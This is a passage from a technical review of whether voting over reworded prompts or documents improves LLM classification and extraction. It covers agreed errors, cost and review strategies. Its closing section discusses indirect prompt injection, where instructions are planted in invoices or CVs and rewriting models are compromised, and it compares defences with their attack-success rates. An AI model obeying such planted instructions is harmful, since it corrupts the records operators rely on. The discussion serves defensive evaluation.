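Rewording can help for a different reason when a classifier labels a kind of text it wasn't trained on. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* tested this with sentiment, toxic comments and news topics. The sentiment classifiers, for example, were trained on Amazon reviews and then labelled text from other sources. A seven-billion-parameter language model rewrote each input four times to resemble the training examples, and the system pooled the predictions for the original and the rewrites.

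The table shows accuracy on the unfamiliar text before and after:

| Classifier | Sentiment | Toxicity | News topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 52.1 → 57.2 | 53.9 → 61.1 | 88.6 → 89.7 |
| T5-Large | 58.1 → 59.8 | 58.8 → 63.8 | 89.0 → 90.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 46.8 → 43.8 | 59.1 → 58.1 | 25.9 → 27.8 |

BERT gained 4.48 points on average and T5 gained 2.66, both small models that the researchers had trained for each task. Falcon, the only general-purpose language model of the three, lost 0.67 points. The paper concludes that the method is unlikely to help people who already use a language model as the classifier. Falcon's result is weak evidence for that, because its accuracy on news was barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four topics.

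This method would be dangerous for extraction because the rewriting prompt includes the instruction to "change the details of the text if necessary". Such changes may leave a review's sentiment intact but could alter a dose or a date. According to the paper, the method would probably bring little benefit to extractive question answering, where the answer is a piece of the supplied text and the text must keep its structure.

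### Finding an answer in a supplied passage

The test closest to extraction is part of *MultiQ&A*, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 376,201 questions, each in its original wording and five rewrites. Some questions came with a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. The rewrites changed the question but not the passage, as when an extraction system rewords the question for one field.

The figures below are averages weighted by the number of questions:

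| Task | Original question | Vote over all six | Average of the six | At least one of six right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is in the passage | 92.1% | 91.0% | 87.2% | 97.4% |
| Multiple choice | 76.3% | 76.8% | 71.8% | 91.6% |
| Free answer, no passage | 55.9% | 53.9% | 51.2% | 67.3% |

When the question came with a passage, voting was 1.1 points less accurate than using the original question alone, probably because the rewrites were answered less accurately. If the original was right 92.1% of the time and all six wordings averaged 87.2%, the five rewrites must have averaged about 86.2%. Voting made up most of the gap between the rewrites and the original, but not all of it. Compared with the average wording instead, voting would have shown a gain of almost four points.

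The prompt for the rewriting model probably made this worse, because it called for "radically different" questions and no later step removed those whose meaning had changed. For example, a question about what breaks down decaying plants in moist forests became one about what type of forest such organisms live in, which has a different answer. A stricter prompt and a check on the rewrites might well turn the one-point loss into a small gain.

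Voting raised accuracy on some tasks, from 47.7% to 54.7% on the MathQA test set and from 70.1% to 77.4% on SciQ science questions without answer options. In MathQA, the six wordings often led to different answers, and at least one was right on 84.5% of questions, so voting had more room to improve accuracy. But the model answered at a high temperature, so repeating the original question six times might have produced the same gain, and the trial did not test this.

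More recent models also show little benefit from voting when they read documents. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models whole contracts and asked whether each contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a given statement. They analysed voting for four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each vote combined the answers to three requests, which were either identical or differed in which statements the model could see, which ones it had to label, and in what order. The gains were small and uncertain, and the models often repeated the same wrong answer. The requests varied in layout, not wording, so this is indirect evidence about paraphrases, but the task is much like filling a field with three allowed values.

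### Stable answers and correct answers

Voting can make answers much steadier without making them more accurate. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 equivalent versions of the instruction for sorting the TREC questions into six types. Liu left the questions unchanged, unlike Li and colleagues, who had reworded them. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the wording, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39.2% to 75.6%.

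Liu then measured how often two prompts, or two votes over groups of prompts, gave a question the same label. For GPT-4o mini, two single prompts matched on about 71% of questions. This rose to nearly 90% for votes over five prompts and about 95% for votes over ten. Some of that rise may come from overlap, because two groups of ten chosen at random from the same 20 prompts have five prompts in common on average.

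For a research team, this is a real benefit. Two people who word their instructions differently will end up with nearly the same dataset. But agreement rises even on items that the model usually gets wrong. Suppose a field has two possible values and each view returns the wrong one 80% of the time:

| | Single views | Votes over five views |
|---|---|---|
| Two results agree | 68% | 89% |
| A result is right | 20% | 6% |

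Liu reports that voting over ten prompts also raised accuracy by about 9%. GPT-4o mini averaged 71.8% with one prompt, so this rise would bring it to about 78%, or to 81% if Liu means percentage points. The best single prompt reached 80.8%. A team with some labelled questions could therefore choose one good prompt and do about as well at a tenth of the cost. Voting is more useful when there are no labels to show which prompt is best, because it protects the team from picking a bad one.

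Liu also had a model sort 1,200 political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact into six levels of truth. Only about 30% of the labels were exactly right, and the average score hardly changed with the prompt. Liu calls this "stubborn consistency" and warns that voting could reinforce such errors. But the individual labels varied more than the term suggests, with pairs of prompts giving the same label on only 46% to 71% of statements.

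*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) found that prompts with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often rewording changes their answers. Murin considers stability and accuracy weakly correlated at best, and adds that prompts may produce different answers because the clinical note allows more than one reading, in which case a vote would hide an ambiguity that a reviewer should see.

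Accuracy can rise while stability falls. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 about 30 contract statements, 12 times each. With identical requests, it gave the same answer every time on 29 statements, and 82.5% of its answers were right. With varied requests, it gave the same answer every time on only 23, but 85.3% of its answers were right. The accuracy difference is too small to be sure of with 30 statements, but someone who looked only at stability would have preferred the identical requests.

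### What a vote costs

The number of views largely determines how many tokens a vote uses, but the rewriting adds to the total. In *MultiQ&A*, rewriting used about 116 million tokens and answering about 602 million. That comes to roughly 1,900 tokens per question for a six-way vote, about seven times the 270 for a single answer.

Kozodoi and colleagues found that paraphrasing raised accuracy about 1.5 times as much per extra dollar as resampling did, and 1.9 times as much per extra call. They recommend starting with four paraphrases. They warn that a gain of one or two points may not justify paying two to six times as much. They think voting is most worthwhile when a single call is right 40% to 80% of the time, but that range is only a rough guide, since Sonnet gained two points from a starting accuracy of 85.5%.

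In extraction, rewording the source text costs the most, because every document needs its own rewrites and each may be as long as the original. Suppose a hospital note has 1,000 tokens, the instruction has 300 and the extracted record has 100. Suppose also that the instruction for rewriting has 300 tokens and that an output token costs five times as much as an input token:

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Relative cost |
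|---|---|---|---|
| One extraction | 1,300 | 100 | 1 |
| Five wordings of the instruction | 6,500 | 500 | 5 |
| Original note and four rewrites | 7,800 | 4,500 | about 17 |

Checking the rewritten notes would add more. Running the five extractions in parallel saves time, but they can't all start until the rewrites are ready.

Voting only on doubtful items can save money. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* measured BERT's uncertainty on each original text and rewrote only those above a threshold, which cut the number of rewrites by 57.74% on average. For sentiment, the system rewrote 56.5% of the texts and kept 4.3 of the 5.1 points gained by rewriting every text. For news, it rewrote under 4% and kept about half of a much smaller gain.

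If the system always runs the original first, and a share $a$ of items then needs one rewriting call and $k$ further answers, the average number of calls per item is

$$1 + a\,(k+1)$$

Voting only on the 42% of items above the uncertainty threshold, with four rewrites each, takes an average of 3.1 calls per item instead of six. This saving is useful only if the uncertainty measure picks out the items that voting can correct. Hellwig and colleagues tried something similar with output orders, and on four-element records they did little better than a random choice.

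Being selective about which items or wordings to use may also preserve much of the gain in stability. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied language models that grade other models' answers. Combining five wordings of the grading prompt on every item costs five times as much as using one, while a selective method kept 86% of the improvement in robustness at about twice the cost. Robustness here means that rewording the prompt changes the grades less, not that the grades are more accurate.

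### What the results suggest for extraction

Voting is best suited to fields with a fixed list of overlapping categories. Most of the gains in classification came from tasks of this kind, such as identifying question types and customer intents. The main reason for admission in Murin's discharge summaries is a similar field. Rewording the instruction is a sensible first test for that field because it leaves the summaries unchanged.

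There is less evidence that voting helps with values copied from a document, such as doses and dates. The closest test is the passage questions in *MultiQ&A*, where voting made the answers slightly worse. The model was old and the rewrites were poor, so the exact loss is a poor guide to how a current system would perform. But poor rewrites could easily cause the same problem again, because teams usually refine their main prompt carefully and may give the rewrites much less attention.

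Rewording source documents has even less support. The successful trials reworded documents for classification, and none of them tested whether rewording preserves the link between a drug, its dose and its start date.

The gain probably depends as much on the model's strength as on the task. Most of the larger gains came from models released in 2023 or earlier, and within the Claude 4.5 family the strongest model gained almost nothing. A team with a weak or inexpensive model might gain a few points on ambiguous fields. With a strong current model, it is safer to assume no gain in accuracy until tests on labelled documents show one.

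## When the views agree on a wrong answer

Some errors survive every rewording. Take an invented line from a letting agent's file:

> On 3 March 2026 the tenant terminated the lease with effect from 30 June 2026.

The field is the termination date, defined as the day the lease ends, so the right answer is 30 June. Suppose the model enters the day on which the tenant acted:

| View | Wording | Termination date returned |
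|---|---|---|
| Original | On 3 March 2026 the tenant terminated the lease with effect from 30 June 2026. | 3 March 2026 |
| First rewrite | The tenant terminated the lease on 3 March 2026, effective 30 June 2026. | 3 March 2026 |
| Second rewrite | Effective 30 June 2026, the tenant terminated the lease on 3 March 2026. | 3 March 2026 |

Both rewrites are faithful, so they have to keep both dates, and the model chooses the wrong one in every view. It misunderstands the field rather than just taking the first date, so moving 30 June to the front doesn't help. The vote returns 3 March with 100% agreement, just as it would return a correct date.

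### How common agreed errors are

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) provides the closest measurement. It tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four financial datasets. Three contain professional exam questions. The fourth, FinQA, asks for figures that the model has to extract and calculate from financial tables. Another model rewrote each question using up to ten kinds of change, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the answer options, and produced three variants for each kind.

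Their consistency score is 1 if the original and its variants all lead to the same answer and 0 if every answer is different. They counted a score of 0.8 or more as high. On a multiple-choice question with four versions, a single dissenting answer lowers the score to 0.59, so a high score there means that all four agree. The counts below cover both models and all kinds of change:

| | Cases | Wrong answers | Error rate |
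|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Lower agreement | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 23,170 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Answers with lower agreement were almost six times as likely to be wrong, but high agreement was so common that 60% of all errors were in high-agreement answers. A stricter threshold would have made little difference, because wrong answers with an agreement score of at least 0.8 made up 5.24% of all cases, and those with a perfect score made up 5.05%.

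On FinQA, the dataset most like extraction, 271 of the 327 errors (83%) had high agreement, compared with 48% to 60% in the exam datasets. Some of these are probably errors in calculation rather than reading. Mistakes in the reference answers would also inflate the figure, because a correct answer that the model gives consistently would be counted as a high-agreement error.

### Why a vote can hurt most questions and still raise the average

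In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) studied the same problem with much weaker models. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each model answered every question at least 64 times with the same prompt. For each question, Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a single answer with the expected accuracy of a vote over 64 answers.

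Voting was less accurate than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because most of the losses were small and a few of the gains were very large. The higher average hid the losses, as in the invented example of easy and hard fields.

Bahuguna fixed the predictions in advance and confirmed them on 151 held-out questions. The Llama result is still weak evidence, because guessing among four options would score 25%. The study also covers only resampling, not rewrites.

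### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often

A plurality vote can overcome frequent errors if the wrong answers differ from one another. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured whether they do. The experiment used two sizes of Qwen3, which can write out its reasoning before answering or answer directly, using the same weights. Each model answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times. Including four other models tested for comparison, the experiment produced 74,944 answers.

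For a question with $n$ wrong answers, of which $n_a$ give the particular wrong answer $a$, the measure is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a\,(n_a - 1)}{n\,(n - 1)}$$

This is the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same. If a model returns four wrong doses, three of them 5 mg and one 2 mg, $C$ is 0.5. The table gives the average over questions with at least two wrong answers:

| Benchmark | 8B, direct | 8B, reasoning | 32B, direct | 32B, reasoning |
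|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning raised the figure in all ten comparisons, though many of the individual differences are uncertain. The two modes also fail on different questions. Reasoning gets far fewer wrong, and those may be harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. Nine comparisons had enough such questions, and reasoning raised the figure in all nine.

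Reasoning is still worth using. On average, fewer than half of the eight sampled answers were right on 36.9% of questions without reasoning and on 13.6% with it. Voting also remained about as useful. On MATH-500, going from one answer to eight removed a quarter of the errors, both for models that reasoned and for models that did not. A reasoning model makes fewer errors, but disagreement among its answers is probably a less reliable way to find the remaining ones during review.

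### Agreement as a confidence signal

A system that sends doubtful records to a person needs agreement to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A standard measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Write $a_R$ for the agreement on a randomly chosen right result and $a_W$ for the agreement on a randomly chosen wrong one. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(a_R > a_W) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(a_R = a_W)$$

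A value of 0.5 means that agreement distinguishes right results from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that every right result has higher agreement than every wrong one.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, calculated it for three sizes of GPT-4.1. They used data from Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, an audit in which 53 people each ran the models on assigned questions, drawing 50 samples per question. The table also gives the accuracy of a single answer and the accuracy of the most frequent answer in the runs with the highest agreement, roughly the top fifth:

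| Model and benchmark | Single answer | Vote, highest agreement | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPQA Diamond | 47% | 59% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GPQA Diamond | 49% | 74% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, GPQA Diamond | 39% | 55% | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1, AIME | 12% | 42% | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, AIME | 26% | 74% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, AIME | 16% | 59% | 0.82 |

The first two columns of figures cover prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, while the AUROC for the mini model also includes prompts that did.

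On the science questions in the first row, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 50 times out of 50 in 227 of 450 runs, but that answer was right only 59% of the time. Some of this agreement on wrong answers may be specific to multiple choice. According to Althoubi, when Ding shuffled the answer options, the accuracy of the majority fell from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement was on a position in the list rather than an answer. A free-text field such as a date has no list of options, but the same problem could arise in a closed field if the prompt always gives its values in the same order.

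For the weakest models, agreement may be useless. Bahuguna grouped the science questions by the share of samples that gave the most frequent answer, and counted how often that answer was right:

| Share of samples giving the top answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Weighting votes by the model's own probabilities doesn't solve this problem. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the most frequent answer, the model typically still gave that sample's answer letter odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next letter. The probabilities gave some indication of which questions the model got right, but not of which conflicting sample to believe. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations clearly beat a plain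 vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

### One favourite wrong answer

Zhang, Tang and colleagues also examined why samples agree on wrong answers. Their baseline explanation is that each question has its own fixed set of answer probabilities, and the samples are independent draws from it. If the model gives one wrong answer 70% of the time, about 70% of the samples will agree on it, even with nothing else linking them.

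They estimated the answer probabilities for each question from its other runs, used them to simulate new runs, and compared agreement on wrong answers in the simulated and real runs. For the GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the real agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. They then ran five open models themselves, using the same prompt throughout, and the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement.

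Unanimous errors usually happen because the model tends to repeat one wrong answer to that question. The part of the gap that this leaves unexplained for GPT-4.1 is relevant to paraphrasing, because each of the 53 people wrote their own prompt. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues let the most common wrong answer vary from run to run, their simulation accounted for more than the whole gap on AIME. That would fit different prompts leading to different wrong answers, which a vote across prompts could outvote. But nobody recorded the temperature or the exact model version, and either could also have varied.

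The most frequent answer also varied between runs. Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared two runs of GPT-4.1 mini on each of 178 science questions, and the most frequent answer differed in 40% of the pairs. Even when at least 98% of the samples in one run agreed, the other run had a different most frequent answer 17% of the time. Near-agreement among samples from one prompt is therefore weaker evidence than near-agreement across several prompts.

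### Whether varied prompts break the pattern

In the financial test, paraphrasing did not reduce the rate of wrong answers with high agreement. These made up 5.3% of cases for GPT 5.5 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with paraphrased questions, compared with 4.9% and 5.0% when Zhang, Gondara and Novikova instead repeated the original question with varied reasoning prompts. On a stricter test, the share of these errors with the identical answer in every variant was practically the same, at 68.5% for the paraphrases and 69.7% for the repeats. The phrasing of the question does not seem to be why either model kept giving the same wrong answers.

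Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried a more drastic kind of variation in a mathematics competition by changing the method of solution. The model, gpt-oss-120b, made eight attempts at each of 50 olympiad-level problems, and the system took a vote weighted by confidence. In the standard version, all eight attempts used the same prompt. In the mixed versions, some attempts had instructions to start with small cases, work backwards from the constraints, or identify the type of problem first.

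| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Eight standard (mean of 21 runs) | 39.3 |
| Five standard, one of each other strategy | 40 |
| Three standard, five others | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| Eight "small cases" | 37 |
| Eight "work backwards" | 39 |
| Eight "identify the type" | 36 |

The three mixed versions show no sign that more diversity improves the vote, but they don't establish Nitarach's conclusion that it makes the vote worse. Each ran only once, and their scores are all within the noise, since the standard version's score had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems from run to run. The separate strategies scored lower on their own, which may explain why mixing them in didn't help, since adding them lowers the average quality of the votes. Nitarach also argues that the errors were already uncorrelated, but the formula used for this gives $-1/(N-1)$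 for $N$ attempts whatever the data, so it can't show whether they were.

This result is compatible with the gain of 1.8 percentage points that Kozodoi and colleagues found from paraphrasing. They reworded the question without changing the method, so a good paraphrase should be about as easy for the model as the original. Their model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoned in at most 200 words on mostly short-answer questions, where the phrasing could plausibly change the answer. The competition model wrote long solutions at a high temperature and could run code, so its eight attempts already varied without any change to the prompt. The competition also had only 50 problems, too few to detect a gain of 1.8 points, which amounts to less than one problem.

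There is little reason to expect rewording to help when the model misunderstands the field, as in the lease example. Using a different strategy in each view, such as "list every date first" or "find the end of the tenancy", might help more. But that changes the task, and no trial has shown that it works in extraction.

### Mixing models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a study by Guneet Kohli, found that nine judge models from seven families tended to make surprisingly similar errors. The study is evidence about mixing models and doesn't involve paraphrases. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a further test, they chose which of two explanations fits a story better. The reference answer to each item was the majority opinion of 100 people.

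| Dataset | Vote of nine judges | Best single judge | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is useful, but nine independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right when unanimous. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and using a standard statistical method for combining annotators, but these recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

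Some of the "errors" are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. An answer that differs from the majority of 100 people may still be defensible. Some extraction items are also ambiguous, such as the reason for admission in Murin's discharge summaries, but others, such as a dose, have a clear correct answer.

### Does agreement track correctness in extraction?

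*Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (Jourlin, 2026) reports an "agreement paradox", in which strong agreement is a sign of error. The paper describes a system that extracts relations from documents and answers questions, using models that run on a single consumer graphics card. Jourlin measured agreement only on HotpotQA, where the model answers questions by combining facts, so the result does not directly show whether the paradox holds for extraction. The extraction stage ran once per text, with no vote, and had an F1 of 0.70 on 500 relations.

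The paradox itself rests on 181 hard questions, which six fine-tuned versions of a small model had all got wrong. Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, then answered each of them five times:

| Agreement | Questions | Vote was right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 84 | 21.4% |
| 40% to under 80% | 74 | 31.1% |
| Under 40% | 23 | 4.3% |

With so few questions, the gap between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Selecting hard questions also makes such a result more likely, because it removes many of the easy ones that the model answers consistently and correctly.

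Across all 500 questions, agreement helped identify which ones to pass to a second model. Jourlin had Phi-4 answer each question five times and passed the 45% of questions with less than 80% agreement to GPT-OSS. Accuracy was 55.2%, compared with 49.6% for Phi-4 alone and 52.4% when the same share of questions was passed on at random. Half of the gain over Phi-4 therefore came from using a second model, and half from choosing the questions by agreement.

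Voting would probably not correct some of the extraction errors that Jourlin lists. In one, the model labelled the link between Lyon and the Rhône as "country" when the right label was the administrative area. In others, it reversed the direction of a part-whole relation. If such errors come from how the model understands the labels, rewording the document will not remove them. It is still unclear whether agreement separates right from wrong records in extraction, and the financial data are the closest evidence.

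### Remedies and their limits

If every view gives the same wrong answer, the vote contains no sign of the error. Evidence has to come from somewhere else.

The easiest check is to have the prompt require a supporting quotation for each value, then search the original document for it, which catches invented quotations. An unchecked citation is weak evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) had 15 models answer legal questions from memory, and only about half of the legal provisions they cited were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or did not exist. A model given the document should do much better, since it only has to copy.

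A genuine quotation can still accompany a wrong value. For the lease, the model can quote the whole sentence correctly and return 3 March, because the sentence contains both dates. A person or a separate model call also has to decide whether the passage supports the value under the field's definition. A model call should preferably ask an open question, such as "On what day does the lease end?", without showing the earlier answer. Even then, the same model may repeat its mistake.

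Rules catch some misreadings that quotations miss. If the form has separate fields for the notice date and the termination date, and the lease requires three months' notice, a program can reject a record that gives 3 March for both. A weaker rule, that the lease can't end before the notice, would let the error through. Rules also fail when real documents don't follow them. *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of whether models can find errors in financial statements, defined a check that depreciation should be about the same in the cash flow statement and the income statement. It left the check out because companies report the figure inconsistently.

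A second source is stronger if it records the same fact independently. The agent's rent ledger, for example, might show that the last payment covers June. For a hospital note, the second source could be the pharmacy's dispensing record. A copy of the same document doesn't help, nor does a summary the same model wrote from it. Even a good second source can be out of date, so a mismatch is a reason to check the extraction but doesn't prove it wrong.

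Asking a second model is easier to arrange but less independent. In the financial test, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both made agreed errors on 159 of the 4,264 cases they had in common, about 3.5 times the number expected if their failures were unrelated. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) distinguishes the errors such a step corrects from the right answers it spoils. Letting a second model overrule the vote could improve a weaker model's results, but the study did not show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone. After a unanimous error, none of the votes is right, so the second model also has to find the right answer itself.

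Sending split votes to a person is worthwhile, but it doesn't catch every error. If 10,000 extracted records followed the same pattern as the financial questions, about 1,030 would have lower agreement, and reviewing all of them would uncover about 350 errors. Another 520 or so errors would remain in the unreviewed records, and routing by disagreement can't catch them, however the operator sets the threshold.

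The only way to learn about those errors is to check some of the unanimous records too. At the same error rate, a reviewer who reads 200 of them, chosen at random, would find about 12 errors. This corrects very little, but it lets the operator estimate that between 3.5% and 10% of the unanimous records are wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend estimating this rate on a small labelled sample before relying on agreement in a new domain. The records must be chosen at random because picking those with the lowest model confidence could miss the same errors. It also helps if reviewers fill in the field from the document before they see the extracted value, because 3 March looks plausible to anyone who reads it next to that sentence.

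An audit can be worth the effort when the errors have a common cause. If eight of the 12 errors are in termination dates, the operator can change the field's description to "the day on which the lease ends, not the day on which anyone gave notice" and run the extraction again on the affected documents. The new description applies to every view, so it can correct a mistake that more paraphrases of the lease would not have fixed.

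## Documents written to mislead the extractor

The letting agent's lease was honest and the model misread it, but other documents come from people who gain if the extraction goes wrong. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, mentions job applicants whose CVs contain hidden text that only the screening software reads.

Accidental brittleness involves wording that nobody chose for its effect on the model, while a deceptive author chooses the wording, the facts or the file's construction for that effect. An error rate measured on last year's invoices is therefore a fair guide to next year's honest invoices, but not to an invoice whose author kept changing it until the system made a mistake.

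Suppose a supplier bills a customer for work at an agreed price of $4,800, and the field is the amount due. A vote over rewrites of the invoice can help with some problems but not others:

| Problem | After a faithful rewrite | What the vote can do |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy wording leads the model to return the deposit | The error may disappear | Correct it if most views are right |
| The supplier chose wording that has this effect | The error may disappear, unless the supplier allowed for rewriting | Correct it in some cases |
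| The invoice gives a false price of $8,400 | Every view contains the false price | Nothing |
| The invoice contains an instruction to the model | The instruction may survive | Help unreliably |
| The model receives a different amount from the one on the page | Every view contains the wrong amount | Nothing |

### False statements

If an invoice lists a price of $8,400 when the true price is $4,800, a faithful paraphrase has to keep the false price, because changing it would fail any check that the meaning was preserved. The model then extracts $8,400 from every paraphrase, and the record matches the invoice but contains the wrong price.

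Language models often accept false statements in their input. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking task in which some of the supporting passages were falsified. The model was fooled in 0.4% of cases with no falsified passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. A larger model might detect more falsehoods about well-known facts, but it has no independent record of what a customer agreed to pay a supplier.

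Combining answers can help when the texts come from different sources. *PRA-RAG* (2026) retrieves eight texts for a question and combines the results from groups of three. In the standard test, one of the eight texts is false. If the groups are chosen at random, only three in eight groups contain it, so most are clean. Rewrites of a single invoice offer no clean majority because they all come from the same document. It might help to check the invoice against the customer's copy of the contract or purchase order, which the supplier can't edit.

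### Planted instructions

An extraction prompt usually puts the operator's instructions and the document in one block of text. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) points out that the model then has to determine from the language alone which parts to treat as instructions. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions to the model inside a document.

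Paraphrasing is one proposed defence. According to *PARSE* (2026), it works well in artificial tests where the planted text has distinctive phrasing, but it also rewrites legitimate wording. This matters for extraction because contracts and invoices are full of genuine commands. If a rewriter softens "payment must arrive by 30 June" to sound less like an instruction, it may also remove the obligation.

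In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared paraphrasing with other defences for software agents, models that carry out computing tasks in many steps. They used 20 planted instructions, up to ten tasks and five models. For the paraphrasing defence, the agent's own model first rewrote incoming text in neutral, factual terms and was told to leave numbers and structured data unchanged.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
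|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| A separate safety classifier | 44% |
| Paraphrasing the incoming text | 42% |
| Labels that mark the text as data | 26% |
| Explicit orders to ignore instructions in the data | 14% |

Paraphrasing made two of the five models more vulnerable, by 2.5 points for GPT-4o mini and 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B. The explicit orders worked best on average, but they lowered Gemma-3-12B's rate of completing its real task by 16.9 points. An operator who adds such orders therefore needs to check that the model still extracts correct records from ordinary documents.

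These figures come from tasks that Nguyen and colleagues chose because attacks often succeeded on them, and they tested some defences on fewer tasks than others. Agents can also fail in more ways than a model that only fills in a form. The study used a single paraphrase without a vote, so its results don't show how much a vote would add. If the same model reads every view, an instruction that survives rewriting could well mislead it in most of them.

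Fixed cleaning rules can be less effective against attacks they were not written for. In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), rules based on four known kinds of attack removed most of the effect of those four but much less of the effect of other kinds. Rules can also delete facts. The rules in *SPILLWAY* (2026), a defence for agents that use tools, remove claims that a payee's bank account has changed. That is sensible for an agent that can make payments, but in an extraction system with a field for bank details, it would be better to keep the new account number and send the record to a person.

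### When the rewriter fails

The rewriting model reads the document before the extractor does, so an instruction planted in the document can affect the rewriting model first. If one call produces all the rewrites, a single failure can corrupt every version of the document except the original.

Suppose the extractor reads every original invoice correctly, but for 10% of hostile invoices the rewriter inserts the same wrong amount into all four rewrites. The wrong amount then wins the vote four to one on those invoices. If each rewrite instead had an independent 10% chance of containing the wrong amount, the vote would be wrong on only about 0.4% of hostile invoices, because at least three of the four rewrites would have to be wrong. Separate calls to the same rewriting model are unlikely to achieve an error rate that low, because each call reads the same planted text.

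The rewriter can also fail in a way that is easy to spot. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), GPT-4o consistently returned the same unrelated sentence instead of a paraphrase until the researchers changed its prompt.

A shared cleaning step creates the same dependence. In *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026), a filter cleaned each passage once before it went to both the model that wrote questions and the model that answered them, so anything the filter missed could affect both. The researchers compared a keyword filter, a small trained classifier and a filter that used a language model to find planted text. The language-model filter did worst, and the models still followed the planted text 66.3% of the time on average.

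The simplest way to avoid a compromised rewriter is to reword only the operator's instruction or question and leave the document alone. If the document itself needs rewriting, the program should first record the original's values, much as *SPILLWAY* builds an index from the raw data before it changes anything. Checking each answer against that record catches an amount that the rewriter invented, but not a swap of the deposit and the total, because both amounts are in the original.

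### What an unchanged majority guarantees

Under strict conditions, a vote comes with a guarantee against changes in the input. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves it for an odd number of voters. Let $x$ be the input and $B(x)$ the set of permitted alterations of it. Suppose more than half of the voters give the same answer $c$ for $x$, and each of those voters also gives $c$ for every altered input in $B(x)$. Then the majority vote $F$ satisfies

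$$F(x') = c \quad \text{for every } x' \in B(x)$$

If three of five voters always return $4,800, the vote will return $4,800 whatever the other two return. This guarantees a stable answer but not a correct one, because if those three always return the wrong amount, say $8,400, the vote will return that instead.

Even when all the voters agree on the original document, altering it can change the result. For example, all five voters might return $4,800 for an invoice as received, but if one permitted alteration makes three of them switch to $8,400, the majority answer becomes $8,400.

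Maloyan's voters are different models that read the same input. In a vote over rewritten documents, each voter is instead a rewriting step followed by an extraction step, so the proof must show that the answer stays the same after an alteration has passed through both. Each voter must also be deterministic, which rules out models with random decoding.

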